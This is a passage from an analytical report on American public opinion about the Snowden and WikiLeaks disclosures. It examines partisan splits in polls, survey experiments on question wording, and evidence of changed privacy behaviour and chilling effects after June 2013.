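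| June 2013 | Tea Party Republicans | Other Republicans | Moderate and conservative Democrats | Liberal Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve of the data collection | 29% | 50% | 61% | 52% |
| Leak served the public interest | 56% | 42% | 45% | 57% |
| Prosecute the leaker | 48% | 61% | 60% | 51% |

Tea Party Republicans and liberal Democrats agreed with each other about the leak more than either agreed with the rest of their own party. The 21-point split among Republicans over the data collection was larger than the 13-point gap between the parties. The splits among Democrats were smaller. Their splits over approval and prosecution were 9 points each, about the largest difference that chance would be likely to produce with 258 liberals in the sample.

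Politicians were divided too. HuffPost's *Fear of Government Rivals Fear of Terrorism* contrasted Senators John McCain and Lindsey Graham, who defended the programme, with the libertarians Rand Paul and Ted Cruz. After the House narrowly voted against limiting the collection of phone records, the political scientist Norman Ornstein said there was "a real division within each party" (Metzker, 2013, *Flap over Spying Shows Party Isn't Everything in U.S. Politics*).

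Concern about civil liberties also grew in both parties after the leak. In October 2010, 25% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats thought anti-terrorism policies had gone too far in restricting civil liberties. By July 2013, 43% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats thought so. Most of the increase came from the same two groups. The share rose from 20% to 55% among registered voters who agreed with the Tea Party, compared with 28% to 40% among other Republicans. It rose from 30% to 50% among liberal Democrats but barely changed among other Democrats (39% and 38%).

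From June 2013 to January 2014, approval of the data collection fell from 45% to 37% among Republicans and from 58% to 46% among Democrats. The Democratic drop is well outside the sampling error, but the Republican drop is just within it. The gap between the parties narrowed from 13 points to 9. It should have widened if the disclosures had divided opinion by party, as leaks are usually expected to do.

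Democrats and Republicans moved slightly apart on prosecution. By January, 62% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans were in favour, a difference that could be due to chance. Here, supporters of the president's party were harder on the leaker.

### The Iraq war and torture

Opinion on the Iraq war was divided by party before any leak. Days after the invasion in March 2003, 89% of Republicans but 53% of Democrats supported the decision to go to war, according to a Pew report quoted by Hot Air (2018), a conservative website. Nationally, 71% supported it. Fifteen years later, Pew Research Center found that 61% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats, including those who leaned toward each party, thought the decision had been right.

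Support had fallen by 28 points among Republicans and 26 among Democrats, and the gap between them narrowed from 36 points to 34. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *With 20-Year Hindsight, Public Opinion and the Iraq War* also dates the division to the first polls after the invasion. The gap existed a year before CBS broadcast the Abu Ghraib photographs, so the photographs could not have created it. They could have widened it for a few months, but two polls 15 years apart would not show that.

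The evidence on torture is weaker, because Pew's steady total could hide opposite shifts in the two parties. With the party shares of 2006, a 10-point shift among Republicans would cancel out if Democrats moved 8 or 9 points the other way. Opinion on media reporting shifted in roughly this way between 2006 and 2013, so the change of president in 2009 could have had a similar effect on opinion about torture.

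### WikiLeaks, from the cables to the campaign emails

Republicans and Democrats hardly differed over WikiLeaks at first. In the week after the Afghan war logs came out, 52% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats who had heard of the release thought it harmed the public interest, a gap small enough to be due to chance. By December 2010, after the release of the diplomatic cables, 75% of Republicans who were following the story thought that release was harmful, compared with 53% of Democrats. In addition, 47% of Republicans said news organisations had gone too far in reporting the cables, compared with 35% of Democrats.

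Other pollsters found the same division that month. Langer Research Associates reported that 74% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats wanted Assange charged. In a *60 Minutes*/*Vanity Fair* poll of 1,058 adults, reported by CBS News, 36% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats called WikiLeaks treasonous.

Republicans were more hostile to the leak than Democrats were, even though the cables embarrassed a Democratic administration, whose secretary of state was Hillary Clinton. This suggests that in 2010 views of secrecy and national security counted for more than party advantage.

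In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails taken from the Democratic National Committee (DNC) and, during the last month of the campaign, from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's presidential campaign. YouGov's *Turnaround in public opinion on latest Wikileaks* (2016) found in October that 12% of Republicans thought the release of Podesta's emails harmed the public interest, compared with the 75% who had said this about the cables in 2010. Among Democrats the figure was 48%, close to the 53% in 2010. The comparison is loose because Pew ran the 2010 poll and YouGov the 2016 one, and because a campaign chairman's emails are not state secrets, so a person could consistently object to one release and not the other.

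Ratings of WikiLeaks itself are better evidence, because YouGov asked about the same organisation over several years. In the summer of 2013 its net rating (the share with a favourable opinion minus the share with an unfavourable one) was −47 among Republicans and −3 among Democrats, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Russia, Putin, WikiLeaks aren’t so bad, GOP voters say*. In YouGov's poll of 10–13 December 2016 it was +27 among Republicans and −28 among Democrats.

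The net rating is the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, so someone who goes from an unfavourable opinion to a favourable one moves it twice. A switch by 37% of Republicans would therefore be enough to produce their 74-point swing, though that is still far more change than chance would explain.

Donald Trump, the Republican nominee, praised WikiLeaks throughout October and told a crowd in North Carolina, "Boy, we love WikiLeaks!" Conservative media promoted the emails, and so did Paul Ryan, the Republican speaker of the House, who often criticised Trump. But the parties had begun to divide earlier. Frankovic (2016), in *Americans and Trump part ways over Russia*, wrote that Democrats had turned against WikiLeaks in the summer, when the difference between the parties was already visible, and that it had become a "chasm" by December. The DNC emails came out in July, so some people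 may have reacted to whom the leak hurt rather than followed Trump.

The same December poll, of 1,465 adults, asked about Snowden. The tables published by YouGov (2016) show almost no difference between the parties.

| December 2016 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinion of WikiLeaks | 53% | 25% |
| Favourable opinion of Snowden | 41% | 38% |
| Approve of Snowden's decision to leak | 43% | 40% |
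| Support prosecuting Snowden | 32% | 33% |
| Support a pardon for Snowden | 33% | 32% |
| Media should report news even from illegally obtained information | 43% | 52% |

Opinion on Snowden divided more by ideology than by party, with 44% of liberals supporting a pardon compared with 26% of conservatives. Republicans liked WikiLeaks twice as much as Democrats did but were less willing to have the media report illegally obtained information (last row), which suggests that they had not adopted a general belief in publishing leaks.

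### Competing explanations

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains public opinion by which messages people receive from politicians, journalists and experts, and which of those they accept. People who pay more attention to politics receive more messages, but they are also better at recognising and rejecting those that conflict with their politics. People answer poll questions from whichever considerations come to mind at the time. If leaders of both parties agree, attentive people in both should move towards the shared view. If leaders disagree, the most attentive people should divide the most.

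The political scientist John Sides applied a similar idea to the NSA in June 2013. He argued that Republican and Democratic voters differed little because leaders of both parties supported the programme (Sides 2013). This explains the narrow gap well. But agreement among leaders should also have made attentive people more supportive, and the people who had heard the most about the programme, Tea Party Republicans and liberal Democrats, were the most critical in their parties. Zaller's theory can explain their views only if they were listening to dissenters such as Paul and Cruz.

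Gabriel Lenz used panel surveys in *Follow the Leader?* (2012) and found that voters seldom switched candidates because of policy. More often they learned where their preferred candidate stood and then adopted that position. On this account, Democrats came to accept the NSA's monitoring because a president they already supported was defending it.

Democratic leaders in Congress gave the same signal. Nancy Pelosi had been a prominent critic of the NSA under Bush, but by 2013 her position had plainly changed. An opinion column in Common Dreams (2013) credited her with almost single-handedly defeating the limit on phone records, which is an exaggeration, since the limit lost by 217 votes to 205.

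People may also trust a president they support with powers they can't inspect. The Los Angeles Times suggested this in 2013, noting that many of the facts were classified. People who reasoned this way could form an opinion without hearing from any leader. Some may also have been responding to real differences between the programmes, above all the court orders.

A change of president helps to tell these explanations apart, because they predict different things:

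- If people respond to the programme, opinion should stay put unless the programme changes, and a change that makes it more acceptable should move both parties the same way.
- If they trust a president they support, both parties should start to move when the new president takes office, in opposite directions.
- If they follow leaders, as Zaller and Lenz argue, opinion should move only after leaders take a position and the public hears about it. Lenz adds that people should keep their party while changing their opinion.

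The 2006 and 2013 polls suggest that the first explanation is incomplete, since the parties moved in opposite directions, though the court orders may still explain part of the Democrats' rise. The October 2010 poll is evidence against the second explanation. Obama had been president for 21 months, yet Republicans still worried more about too little protection than about civil liberties, by 58% to 25%. Their views changed after a leak brought surveillance into the news and some Republican politicians attacked the surveillance. However, few people may have been thinking about surveillance in 2010, in which case distrust of Obama had no reason to affect their answers.

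The polls from December 2016 favour the third explanation, because Republicans reversed their view of WikiLeaks, which Trump had praised, but did not differ from Democrats on Snowden. Party advantage would explain the change on WikiLeaks just as well, because the emails it published hurt Clinton. Snowden's documents by then helped neither party.

Separating Lenz's account from Zaller's would require a panel survey that interviewed the same people before and after their leader spoke, but all of these polls drew fresh samples. Trump's reversal on Section 702 offers a clearer test than 2013 did, because the law stayed much the same while he went from its most powerful critic to its defender. If Republican voters' support for Section 702 rose in early 2025, when he returned to office, trust in the president would be the better explanation. If it rose only after he asked for the renewal in 2026,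 they were following his lead.

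## What survey experiments show about wording and information

Three polls taken within six days in June 2013 disagreed on whether most Americans accepted the NSA's phone tracking. Pew Research Center's *Public Says Investigate Terrorism, Even If It Intrudes on Privacy* (2013), a poll of 1,004 adults run with the *Washington Post*, found that 56% thought the tracking acceptable and 41% unacceptable. Gallup's *Americans Disapprove of Government Surveillance Programs* (2013) found that 37% of 1,008 adults approved and 53% disapproved. *Most disapprove of gov't phone snooping of ordinary Americans*, by Dutton, De Pinto and colleagues, reported a CBS News poll of 1,015 adults in which 38% approved and 58% disapproved.

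Sampling error can't explain the 19-point gap between the Pew and Gallup polls. Given their margins of error (3.7 points for Pew and 4 for Gallup), chance would rarely put them more than about 5.4 points apart. Opinion may have moved a little during the week, since Snowden named himself on 9 June, but a fall of 19 points in a day or two is hard to believe. The difference in question wording is a more likely explanation.

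### What each question told people

iMediaEthics' *Why 3 Polls on NSA Snooping Produce Wildly Contradictory Results* printed the wording of all three, along with the questions that came just before.

| | Pew/*Washington Post*, 6–9 June | CBS News, 9–10 June | Gallup, 10–11 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was doing it | "the National Security Agency" | "federal government agencies" | "a federal government agency" |
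| What they were doing | "getting secret court orders to track telephone call records of MILLIONS of Americans" | "collecting phone records of ordinary Americans" | compiling "telephone call logs and internet communications" |
| Why | "in an effort to investigate terrorism", with the purpose repeated at the end | "in order to reduce the threat of terrorism" | "as part of its efforts to investigate terrorism", mentioned one question earlier |
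| Answers offered | Acceptable or unacceptable | Approve or disapprove | Approve or disapprove |
| Question just before | Whether investigating terrorism or protecting privacy matters more | How closely people followed the news, after one on losing privacy | How closely people followed the news |
| Result | 56%–41% | 38%–58% | 37%–53% |

Only Pew's question mentioned courts, and only Gallup's included internet communications. CBS's phrase "ordinary Americans" makes people think of someone innocent. This probably affected the answers, because 75% approved when CBS asked about the phone records of people the government suspected of terrorism.

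The polls also differed in the answers they offered. Gallup asked whether people approved of the programme and Pew whether they found it acceptable, and a person can find something acceptable without approving of it. In Gallup's *Examining Americans' Attitudes About the NSA Surveillance Program*, Frank Newport used this difference to reconcile the two results. Gallup had asked the people who disapproved whether such a programme could be right in some circumstances, and 21% of all adults disapproved but said it could. Adding them to the 37% who approved gives 58%, close to Pew's 56%.

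The match may be partly coincidence. Gallup asked only opponents the follow-up question, so their answers could only raise the total. Someone who thinks the programme would be justified in some circumstances, such as a war, has not accepted it now.

iMediaEthics blamed the order of the questions. Pew's respondents had just chosen between investigating terrorism and protecting privacy, and 62% had chosen investigation, so calling the NSA's programme acceptable was the consistent next answer. CBS had first asked people whether they worried about losing privacy. Gallup asked about privacy only after its main question, yet its result was almost the same as CBS's. That suggests CBS's earlier question did little, while Pew's may have done more, but Pew's wording also differed from the other two in at least four ways.

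Other polls that month spread the results further:

- YouGov asked whether collecting and analysing Americans' phone records was "justified" or "unnecessary" as a way to combat terrorism. Only 22% said it was justified, and 23% were unsure, according to the Los Angeles Times.
- Rasmussen Reports described secret collection "regardless of whether there is any suspicion of wrongdoing" (Rasmussen Reports' *Questions*, 2013). In Rasmussen Reports' *What They Told Us* (2013), support was 26%.
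- In Fox News' *Voters oppose NSA program, most lack trust in government*, 32% of voters chose "acceptable government action to help prevent terrorism" and 62% chose an "unacceptable and alarming invasion of privacy rights".
- A *Time* magazine poll put approval at 48%, according to ABC News' *Most Back NSA Surveillance Efforts* (2013).

The share with no opinion also varied by pollster: 2% in Pew's poll, about 10% in Gallup's and 23% in YouGov's. When an interviewer offers two answers, many people without a view will pick one.

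### Pew's experiment

Comparing published polls can't show which phrase mattered, because each pair of questions differs in several ways at once. Pew therefore ran an experiment a month later. In Pew Research Center's *Government Surveillance* (2013), interviewers asked 2,002 adults on 11–14 and 18–21 July whether they would favour or oppose a government programme, and a computer varied four parts of the description at random:

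- whether the government collected records, such as dates, times and phone numbers (metadata), or the content of the messages
- whether it collected them from phone calls or emails
- whether the question included the words "with court approval"
- whether it included "as part of anti-terrorism efforts"

Four parts with two options each made 16 versions, each heard by about 125 people. That is too few to compare single versions reliably. Pew instead measured the effect of the court phrase by comparing the roughly 1,000 people who heard it with the roughly 1,000 who didn't. Both groups heard the same mix of the other three parts, so only the phrase could have produced a systematic difference.

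Support was 12 points higher when the question included "with court approval" and 9 points higher when it mentioned anti-terrorism efforts. If each half of the sample is about as precise as Pew's June sample, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 points, so it is unlikely to explain either effect. Collecting metadata drew more support than collecting content. Whether the programme covered phone calls or emails made almost no difference.

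Pew merged the phone and email versions because the distinction made little difference, which left eight descriptions with about 250 people each. Support was highest, at 41%, for collecting metadata with court approval to fight terrorism, and lowest, at 16%, for collecting content when the description mentioned neither court approval nor terrorism. If the effects simply add up, mentioning court approval and terrorism accounts for 21 points of that 25-point gap, and the type of data accounts for about 4. With groups of 250, the estimate for the type of data could easily be off by several points.

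The experiment also gives a better idea than Pew's regular survey that month of how much court oversight itself matters to people. In the regular survey, those who thought the courts adequately limited the data collection approved of it by 75% to 21%, while those who thought the limits inadequate disapproved by 62% to 36% (Pew Research Center). The gap in approval was 39 points, compared with 12 in the experiment, probably in part because people who already like a programme are inclined to assume that someone supervises it. But hearing three words may not convince a sceptic that the courts are really in control, so 12 points could understate the effect of oversight that people believed in.

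Republicans and Democrats reacted to the phrases in much the same way, as did older and younger people. This suggests that wording does not explain why the parties exchanged positions between 2006 and 2013. The mention of court orders in the later question could have raised support by a dozen points, but it should have done so in both parties, and acceptance fell among Republicans.

### Programmes that might exist and programmes that do

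Every version in the experiment drew more opposition than support. Yet when Pew asked its regular question of a separate sample on 17–21 July, 50% approved of the data collection and 44% disapproved. Support for the most favourable version in the experiment was 9 points below that 50%, although it should have been higher, because the regular question mentioned terrorism but not courts or metadata.

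Pew's explanation is that the two questions asked about different things. The experiment asked whether people "would" favour the government collecting data, because some of its descriptions didn't match the real programme. The regular question asked whether they approved of the collection already under way. People may be readier to accept something the government already does, perhaps because they assume officials had reasons for starting it or because they haven't noticed any harm.

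Two other polls from June also showed more concern when the question was hypothetical. Gallup asked how concerned people would be about their privacy rights if the government had computerised logs of their calls or internet communications, and 57% said very or somewhat. A day earlier, CBS had asked people about the government currently collecting their phone records, and 38% were at least somewhat concerned.

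However, Pew did not assign the verb tense at random, and the questions differed in other ways. In Pew Research Center's *July 11-14 and 18-21, 2013 Omnibus surveys* (2013), every version of the experimental question described the government as collecting information from "nearly all" calls or emails in the country, while the regular question had no wording about scale. Some people who approved of "the government's collection of telephone and internet data" may have been thinking of suspects, and would have objected to a programme that covered everyone. The experiment also offered "favor" and "oppose" instead of "approve" and "disapprove". Pew's account is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment that varied only the tense.

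### Reminders of terrorism before Snowden

Mentioning terrorism affected survey answers about surveillance even before Snowden's leak. *Will You Accept the Government's Friend Request?* (Siegel 2013) reports an online experiment from October 2008 with 883 registered voters. Half were asked whether they agreed with the government "monitoring internet usage". The other half got the same question with the words "in an effort to prevent terrorism" added.

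The addition raised support by more than three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale, but it mostly softened opposition. Siegel scored answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and the average among people who never used social networks rose from 0.98 to about 1.80, still below the neutral point of 2.

Siegel also found that the phrase had less effect on people who spent more time on social networks, and hardly any on the heaviest users. He suggested that these people had already thought about privacy when deciding what to share. This part of the result is shaky because only 41 people spent an hour or more a day on such sites, and the pattern passes the usual test of significance only if one assumes its direction in advance. The main effect doesn't have that problem, and it shows that a few words could shift opinion on surveillance years before the public knew what the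 NSA was doing.

### Whether learning about surveillance creates opposition

Snowden hoped that Americans would turn against the surveillance once they knew about it. The wording experiments change how a pollster describes a programme, not how much people know about it, so they don't test this hope. Valentino, Neuner and colleagues (2020) tested it directly in *Testing Snowden's Hypothesis*, using a nationally representative survey and two experiments.

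They considered several possible sources of opinion: knowledge of the surveillance, fear of terrorism, a sense of being personally at risk, and empathy for vulnerable groups other than one's own. They included empathy because they reasoned that most citizens expect the government to use surveillance against other people, not against them. Whether citizens object would then depend on how much they care about those people.

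In the survey, Americans knew more about government surveillance than many observers assumed, but those who knew more supported it about as much as those who knew less. Empathy for other groups strongly predicted opposition, even after allowing for many other factors. The experiments matter because a survey alone can't rule out that some unmeasured trait explains both. In the experiments, empathy for other groups increased opposition, but information about actual surveillance practices did not.

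Pew's figures from July 2013 support part of this account. Among people who believed the government had listened to their calls or read their emails, 40% still approved of the programme, compared with 50% of the whole population. Approval was lower, at 36%, among all those who thought the courts' limits were inadequate.

The finding about information is a serious problem for Snowden's theory, but it applies better to the later months of a leak than to the first day. Most Americans had heard something about the programmes by mid-June 2013, and an experiment that describes surveillance to people who already know the outline gives them little new information. To test the first day, researchers would need a secret that respondents had never heard of, and they can't normally get one. They could invent a programme, but then they would learn how people react to a story that might not be true. Interviewing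 the same people before and after a real leak would give better evidence, but researchers would need luck to have done the first interviews in time.

Awareness of surveillance can also change behaviour without changing opinion. Elizabeth Stoycheff of Wayne State University tested whether reminding people of government monitoring would make them less willing to express unpopular views online, according to Social Science Space's *International Debate* (2016). She surveyed participants about their politics, then showed them a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes on ISIS in Iraq. Social Science Space reports 224 participants, while Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports 255.

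When reminded of surveillance, people who supported or tolerated it said they were more willing to comment if they thought most others agreed with them, and less willing if they thought they were in the minority. These two groups made up most of the sample. The result is surprising, because one might expect surveillance to silence its opponents. But Stoycheff randomly assigned only the reminder, not people's attitudes to surveillance, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how readily they conform. The study also asked about willingness to comment on a made-up post, which is weaker evidence than whether people stay silent on a real one.

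### Judging leakers and leaked material

People judge a leaker, the leaked material and the outlets that publish it separately. In Gallup's June 2013 poll, 44% said Snowden was right to give the information to the press and 42% said he was wrong, but 59% said the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* were right to publish it. Pollsters can therefore get a favourable or unfavourable headline about a leak by choosing which of these to ask about, even if every question is unbiased.

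There are fewer experiments on leaks than on surveillance. The working paper *Hacking the discourse* reports an online experiment, prompted by the 2016 election, in which people found leaked emails more credible than other political information from anonymous sources. Leaked documents may seem believable because they don't appear to have been written for the public. This helps real leakers, but also anyone who forges documents or mixes false ones with real ones.

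Joseph (2018), in *National Security Whistleblowing*, proposed that punishment affects whether the public believes a leaker. The public usually can't check claims about secret programmes. If leakers go unpunished, someone with a false story has little to lose by telling it. If they face prison, only people with a strong reason will come forward, and the public has more reason to believe them. The theory also predicts that punishment will keep some people who have seen genuine abuses quiet.

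Joseph planned to test this on 300 American adults recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One group would read that the government consistently prosecutes leakers, with examples of people who went to prison. Another would read that prosecution is difficult, with examples such as Daniel Ellsberg, who gave the press the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War and whose case a judge dismissed. A third would read about whistleblowers without learning what happened to them. Everyone would then estimate the percentage of whistleblowers who tell the truth.

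The registered plan contains no results, and its design would make any result hard to interpret. One of the punished leakers, Lawrence Franklin, passed information about Iran policy to a lobbying group, while the two who escaped punishment had gone to the press to expose official wrongdoing. The groups would therefore read about leakers who differed in motive as well as in whether they were punished. If the first group trusted whistleblowers less, the reason might be what Franklin did rather than the punishment.

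### How to read the trend lines

Newport argued that people rarely have a fixed opinion ready for a pollster, especially on a new and complicated subject. They form one when asked, as Zaller also argued. In Pew's July 2013 survey, for example, 53% agreed that the media report too much information that could harm anti-terrorism programmes, and 56% agreed that the government keeps too much about those programmes secret. If the two answers were independent, about 30% of people would agree with both (0.53 × 0.56), and 28% did. People evidently didn't treat secrecy and openness as two ends of one scale, so the same person could answer differently depending on whether a question brought to mind leaks or official secrecy.

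This makes it risky to join answers to different questions into a trend. Approval of the NSA's data collection fell 8 points, from 48% in mid-June 2013 to 40% the following January. Starting instead from the 56% who found phone tracking acceptable in early June would make the fall look like 16 points, but half of that is the difference between two questions asked about a week apart.

Keeping the wording constant removes that error, but people can come to understand the same words differently. People who had heard about the federal judge's ruling against the phone records programme in December 2013 may have thought of it when Pew repeated its approval question in January. If so, the ruling affected their answers much as a phrase in the question would have. The court phrase in the experiment shifted answers by 12 points and approval fell by 8, so the ruling could explain the fall, but the comparison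 doesn't prove that it did.

Random assignment can show that a phrase caused a difference in answers, which a trend line can't. But the Pew and Siegel experiments measured that difference seconds after people heard the phrase, so they don't show whether it would have lasted until the next day. Each respondent also heard only one description, with no reply. After a real leak, officials say that judges supervise the programme and critics answer that the judges meet in secret, often in the same broadcast, and the effects of the two messages may cancel out. People can also change the channel, which respondents can't easily do. But a single sentence is much weaker than months of coverage in which party leaders take sides, so experiments may also understate the effect of a long-running leak.

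Strong opinions seem to depend less on wording. In Pew's poll of early June, 30% felt strongly that the tracking was acceptable and 27% felt strongly that it was unacceptable. iMediaEthics pointed out that about 30% in Gallup's poll said such a programme would never be right. The two polls differed by 12 points on total opposition but by only about 3 points on firm opposition. They measured firmness differently, so the agreement could be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that officials in June 2013 faced a committed minority of opponents of perhaps three in ten, a similar number of firm supporters, and a large remainder whose answers depended on the wording.

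## What people did after the Snowden disclosures

Records of behaviour, such as web searches, are a useful check on polls, where the wording of a question can shift answers by a dozen points. After June 2013, Americans looked up Snowden, mostly ignored tools that would have made them harder to monitor, and may have read less about terrorism.

### What people told Pew they had done

Pew's main survey of what people did after the disclosures was small. *Americans’ Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden* (Shelton, Rainie and Madden, 2015) is based on an online questionnaire that 475 adults completed between 26 November 2014 and 3 January 2015, with a margin of error of 5.6 points. The research company GfK invited 1,537 members of its randomly recruited panel to join a series of privacy surveys. Of these, 607 completed the first survey and 475 completed this one, the third. People who care about privacy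 may have been more likely to stay, which would exaggerate how many took precautions.

In this survey, 31% of respondents had heard a lot about the government's data collection and 56% had heard a little. The total of 87% had barely changed since June 2013, but the share who had heard a lot had fallen 20 points, from 51%. That fall is more than three times what chance would normally produce, though part of it may come from the switch from telephone interviews to an online form.

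Pew asked only the 417 people who had heard something whether they had acted "in an effort to hide or shield" information from the government. Of these, 34% had taken at least one step, which is 30% of all adults. Most of the steps were small:

- 17% had changed their privacy settings on social media
- 15% used social media less often, and 15% avoided certain apps
- 14% spoke more in person instead of online or by phone
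- 13% avoided certain terms in online messages, and 11% avoided search terms that might attract scrutiny

Some of these steps offered little protection from the NSA. Privacy settings hide posts from other users, but not from a government that can order the company to hand them over. Few people adopted stronger tools. In this sample, 4% had started encrypting calls or texts, and 2%, or about eight people, had used Tor, which hides who is visiting a website by passing the traffic through several relays.

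Many people didn't know that privacy tools existed (39% had not heard of Tor), and 54% thought suitable tools would be hard to find. Others worried that using them would look suspicious. They had some reason to, since 49% of the whole sample thought it acceptable for the government to monitor someone who used encryption to hide files.

A larger share, 25%, had adopted more complex passwords since learning of the programmes. Pew did not mention hiding from the government in that question, and one respondent gave the hacking of retailers as the reason. Pew stressed in its report that some people had changed their behaviour, while the public radio station WFDD ran the story under the headline *Most Americans' Behavior Unchanged After Snowden Revelations, Study Finds*.

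Pew also asked those who had heard of the programmes whether recent news had made them more or less confident that the programmes served the public interest, and 61% said less while 37% said more. Pew offered no option for unchanged confidence, so some of the 61% had probably not changed their minds much. Among Republicans and people leaning Republican, 70% said they were less confident, compared with 55% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. Pew found no notable party difference in behaviour, though a sample this small could miss a gap of 10 points.

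### Looking up surveillance and privacy tools

People can misremember what they did, and Pew had no survey from before the leak that asked about the same steps. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch 2015) avoided both problems by using computer records made at the time. The study followed American internet users from May 2013 to January 2014, mainly through Microsoft's search engine, Bing. It compared the weeks after 6 June, when the first reports on PRISM appeared, with the three weeks before. It measured the share of all Bing users who entered each search term, so that a general rise in searching would not affect the result.

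Interest in privacy barely rose. The share of people searching for "privacy" went up by at most 0.003 percentage points in the first week, or three people in every 100,000. The share searching for PRISM rose by 0.01 points that week and then fell back. By comparison, the birth of Prince George in July raised the share searching for "royal baby" by 1.5 points in a day.

Reading about the subject rose more, but only for a few weeks. Views of Wikipedia's article on privacy rose 23% at first and were back to normal by the second week. Views of the article on surveillance rose 75% and took until the fifth week to return to normal. Tor gained at most 15,000 American users, an increase of up to 10%, which was significant only in the third to fifth weeks. The share of Internet Explorer users who opened the browser's privacy settings rose by up to 2.8 percentage points, but Preibusch couldn't tell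 whether they changed any settings.

Interest lasted longer on two measures. People kept visiting pages about Snowden himself, and visits to Microsoft's privacy statement stayed above their earlier level for all 30 weeks. Preibusch had no comparable figures for the year before, so the rise in visits to the privacy statement may have been seasonal.

These records also help answer whether a leak published in instalments holds attention. The number of new web pages mentioning Snowden, PRISM or surveillance showed no downward trend over the 30 weeks. Searches for Snowden and the NSA jumped again in the autumn, by up to 0.06 points, so new events did revive interest, but only briefly. By the spring of 2014, Google search interest in the NSA had fallen to 19% of its peak, roughly twice its level before the leak, according to Lawfare's *Mining Big Data for Public Opinion on NSA*. Instalments may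 therefore have helped keep interest somewhat higher, but nowhere near its level in June.

Searches for "privacy" rose most in two later weeks, by 0.03 and 0.05 points, which was at least ten times the rise after the first Snowden stories. In those weeks, the press reported that Facebook had removed a privacy setting and that Google had removed privacy features from Gmail and Android. Surveillance was still in the news, but the timing suggests that people reacted more to changes in services they used than to a secret programme.

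The main rival explanation for the weak response is that worried people left Bing. Early reports named Microsoft as one of the companies involved in PRISM, and DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, attributed a rise in its daily searches to PRISM. In Pew's survey, 10% of those aware of the programmes had used a search engine that kept no history. Preibusch, however, thought Bing's users might be more concerned about privacy than most, in which case his small increases would be overestimates. His data are not enough to measure either effect.

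### Avoiding sensitive topics

Alex Marthews, of the non-profit Digital Fourth, and Catherine Tucker, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked for Google searches that people had stopped making. Many of their search terms came from a list that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, according to Priceonomics. Independent raters scored the terms for sensitivity, including whether a search might get someone into trouble with the government. The paper's first version, from 2014, covered 282 terms in 11 countries, according to the abstract on The Living Library.

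After June 2013, people searched less for terms that might get them in trouble with the government. Searches for sensitive terms fell 5%, according to the summary in Penney (2016), *Chilling Effects*. Americans did not cut back on personally embarrassing searches, such as "escorts", though people in other countries did. This is consistent with Americans having become warier of the government in particular. Some press reports claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

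The data ended in mid-December 2013, so they can't show whether the fall lasted beyond six months. Google reports each term's share of all searches, on a scale of 0 to 100, rather than the number of searches, and that share can drop because people are searching more for other things. Some users may also have made the same searches elsewhere.

Jonathon Penney had a longer record and actual counts. He chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched the department's list of terrorism terms, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and added up their views for each month from January 2012 to August 2014. The total came to over 81 million. He then fitted this equation:

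views = b₀ + b₁ × (months since the start) + b₂ × (1 after June 2013, 0 before) + b₃ × (months since June 2013) + error

Here b₁ is the monthly trend before the leak, b₂ is the sudden change in June 2013, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards. If the leak frightened readers away, b₂ should be negative, and readership should not recover if the effect lasted or grew. Penney ran the same calculation on articles that should not worry anyone.

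| Wikipedia articles | Sudden fall in June 2013 | Monthly trend before | Monthly trend after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 on terrorism | 34% | +47,000 views | +12,000 |
| 47 on terrorism, without "Hamas" | 24% | +41,000 | −26,000 |
| 30 on terrorism that raters found most sensitive | 26% | +26,000 | −12,000 |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | 19% | +3,000 | −4,000 |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | −11,000 | −9,000 |
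| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | +114 million | +67 million |

The trend changed by more than chance would explain only in the second and third rows.

Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, announced in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that traffic had dropped "nearly 30 percent". That figure includes the 15% fall across Wikipedia as a whole. Penney's more cautious estimate is 10 points, the difference between that 15% and the fall of nearly 25% in the articles without "Hamas". Traffic to the most sensitive articles fell only 7 points more than traffic to the articles on domestic security. But once Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last, the fall in the security articles was no longer statistically significant, while the fall in the terrorism articles remained at 25%.

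The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker. With all 48 articles included, the change in trend could be due to chance. Penney removed the article "Hamas" because wars in Gaza had increased its readership, which reached 1.2 million views in July 2014 compared with about 72,000 in a typical month. That is a good reason, but the result then depends on which news events one removes.

The Boston Marathon bombing may matter more. It killed three people on 15 April 2013, two months before the leak. Many people probably looked up terrorism and homemade bombs in April and May, the last months before Penney's break. Interest would have fallen afterwards even without the leak, and the articles on infrastructure would not have shown the same fall. The bombing could also explain part of the fall in Google searches. Refitting the equation without April and May 2013 would be a simple test.

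Penney's figures are also limited because they count page views from all over the world, not just American readers, and don't show whether people read the same information on another site. When 415 paid online workers rated how likely they would be to avoid each of his topics if they knew the government was monitoring them, the average was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint.

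### Why curiosity could fade while caution lasted

Preibusch found that the response faded within weeks, while Penney found signs that it lasted more than a year. Both can be right because they measured different behaviour. Preibusch mostly counted actions that take effort, such as searching for news or installing a tool, and a person who has read about surveillance once has little reason to look it up again. Penney measured people avoiding articles, which takes no effort and can become a habit even for someone who no longer follows the news about the NSA.

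Pew's survey gives this account some support. Eighteen months after the first stories, 11% of those aware of the programmes, or about 10% of adults, said they had avoided certain search terms. If these people had made a tenth of all searches on sensitive subjects and then stopped completely, those searches would have fallen by 10%. That is close to Penney's cautious estimate and twice the fall measured on Google. The comparison is rough, since people who avoid such searches may never have made many, and the readers in Penney's study were not all American.

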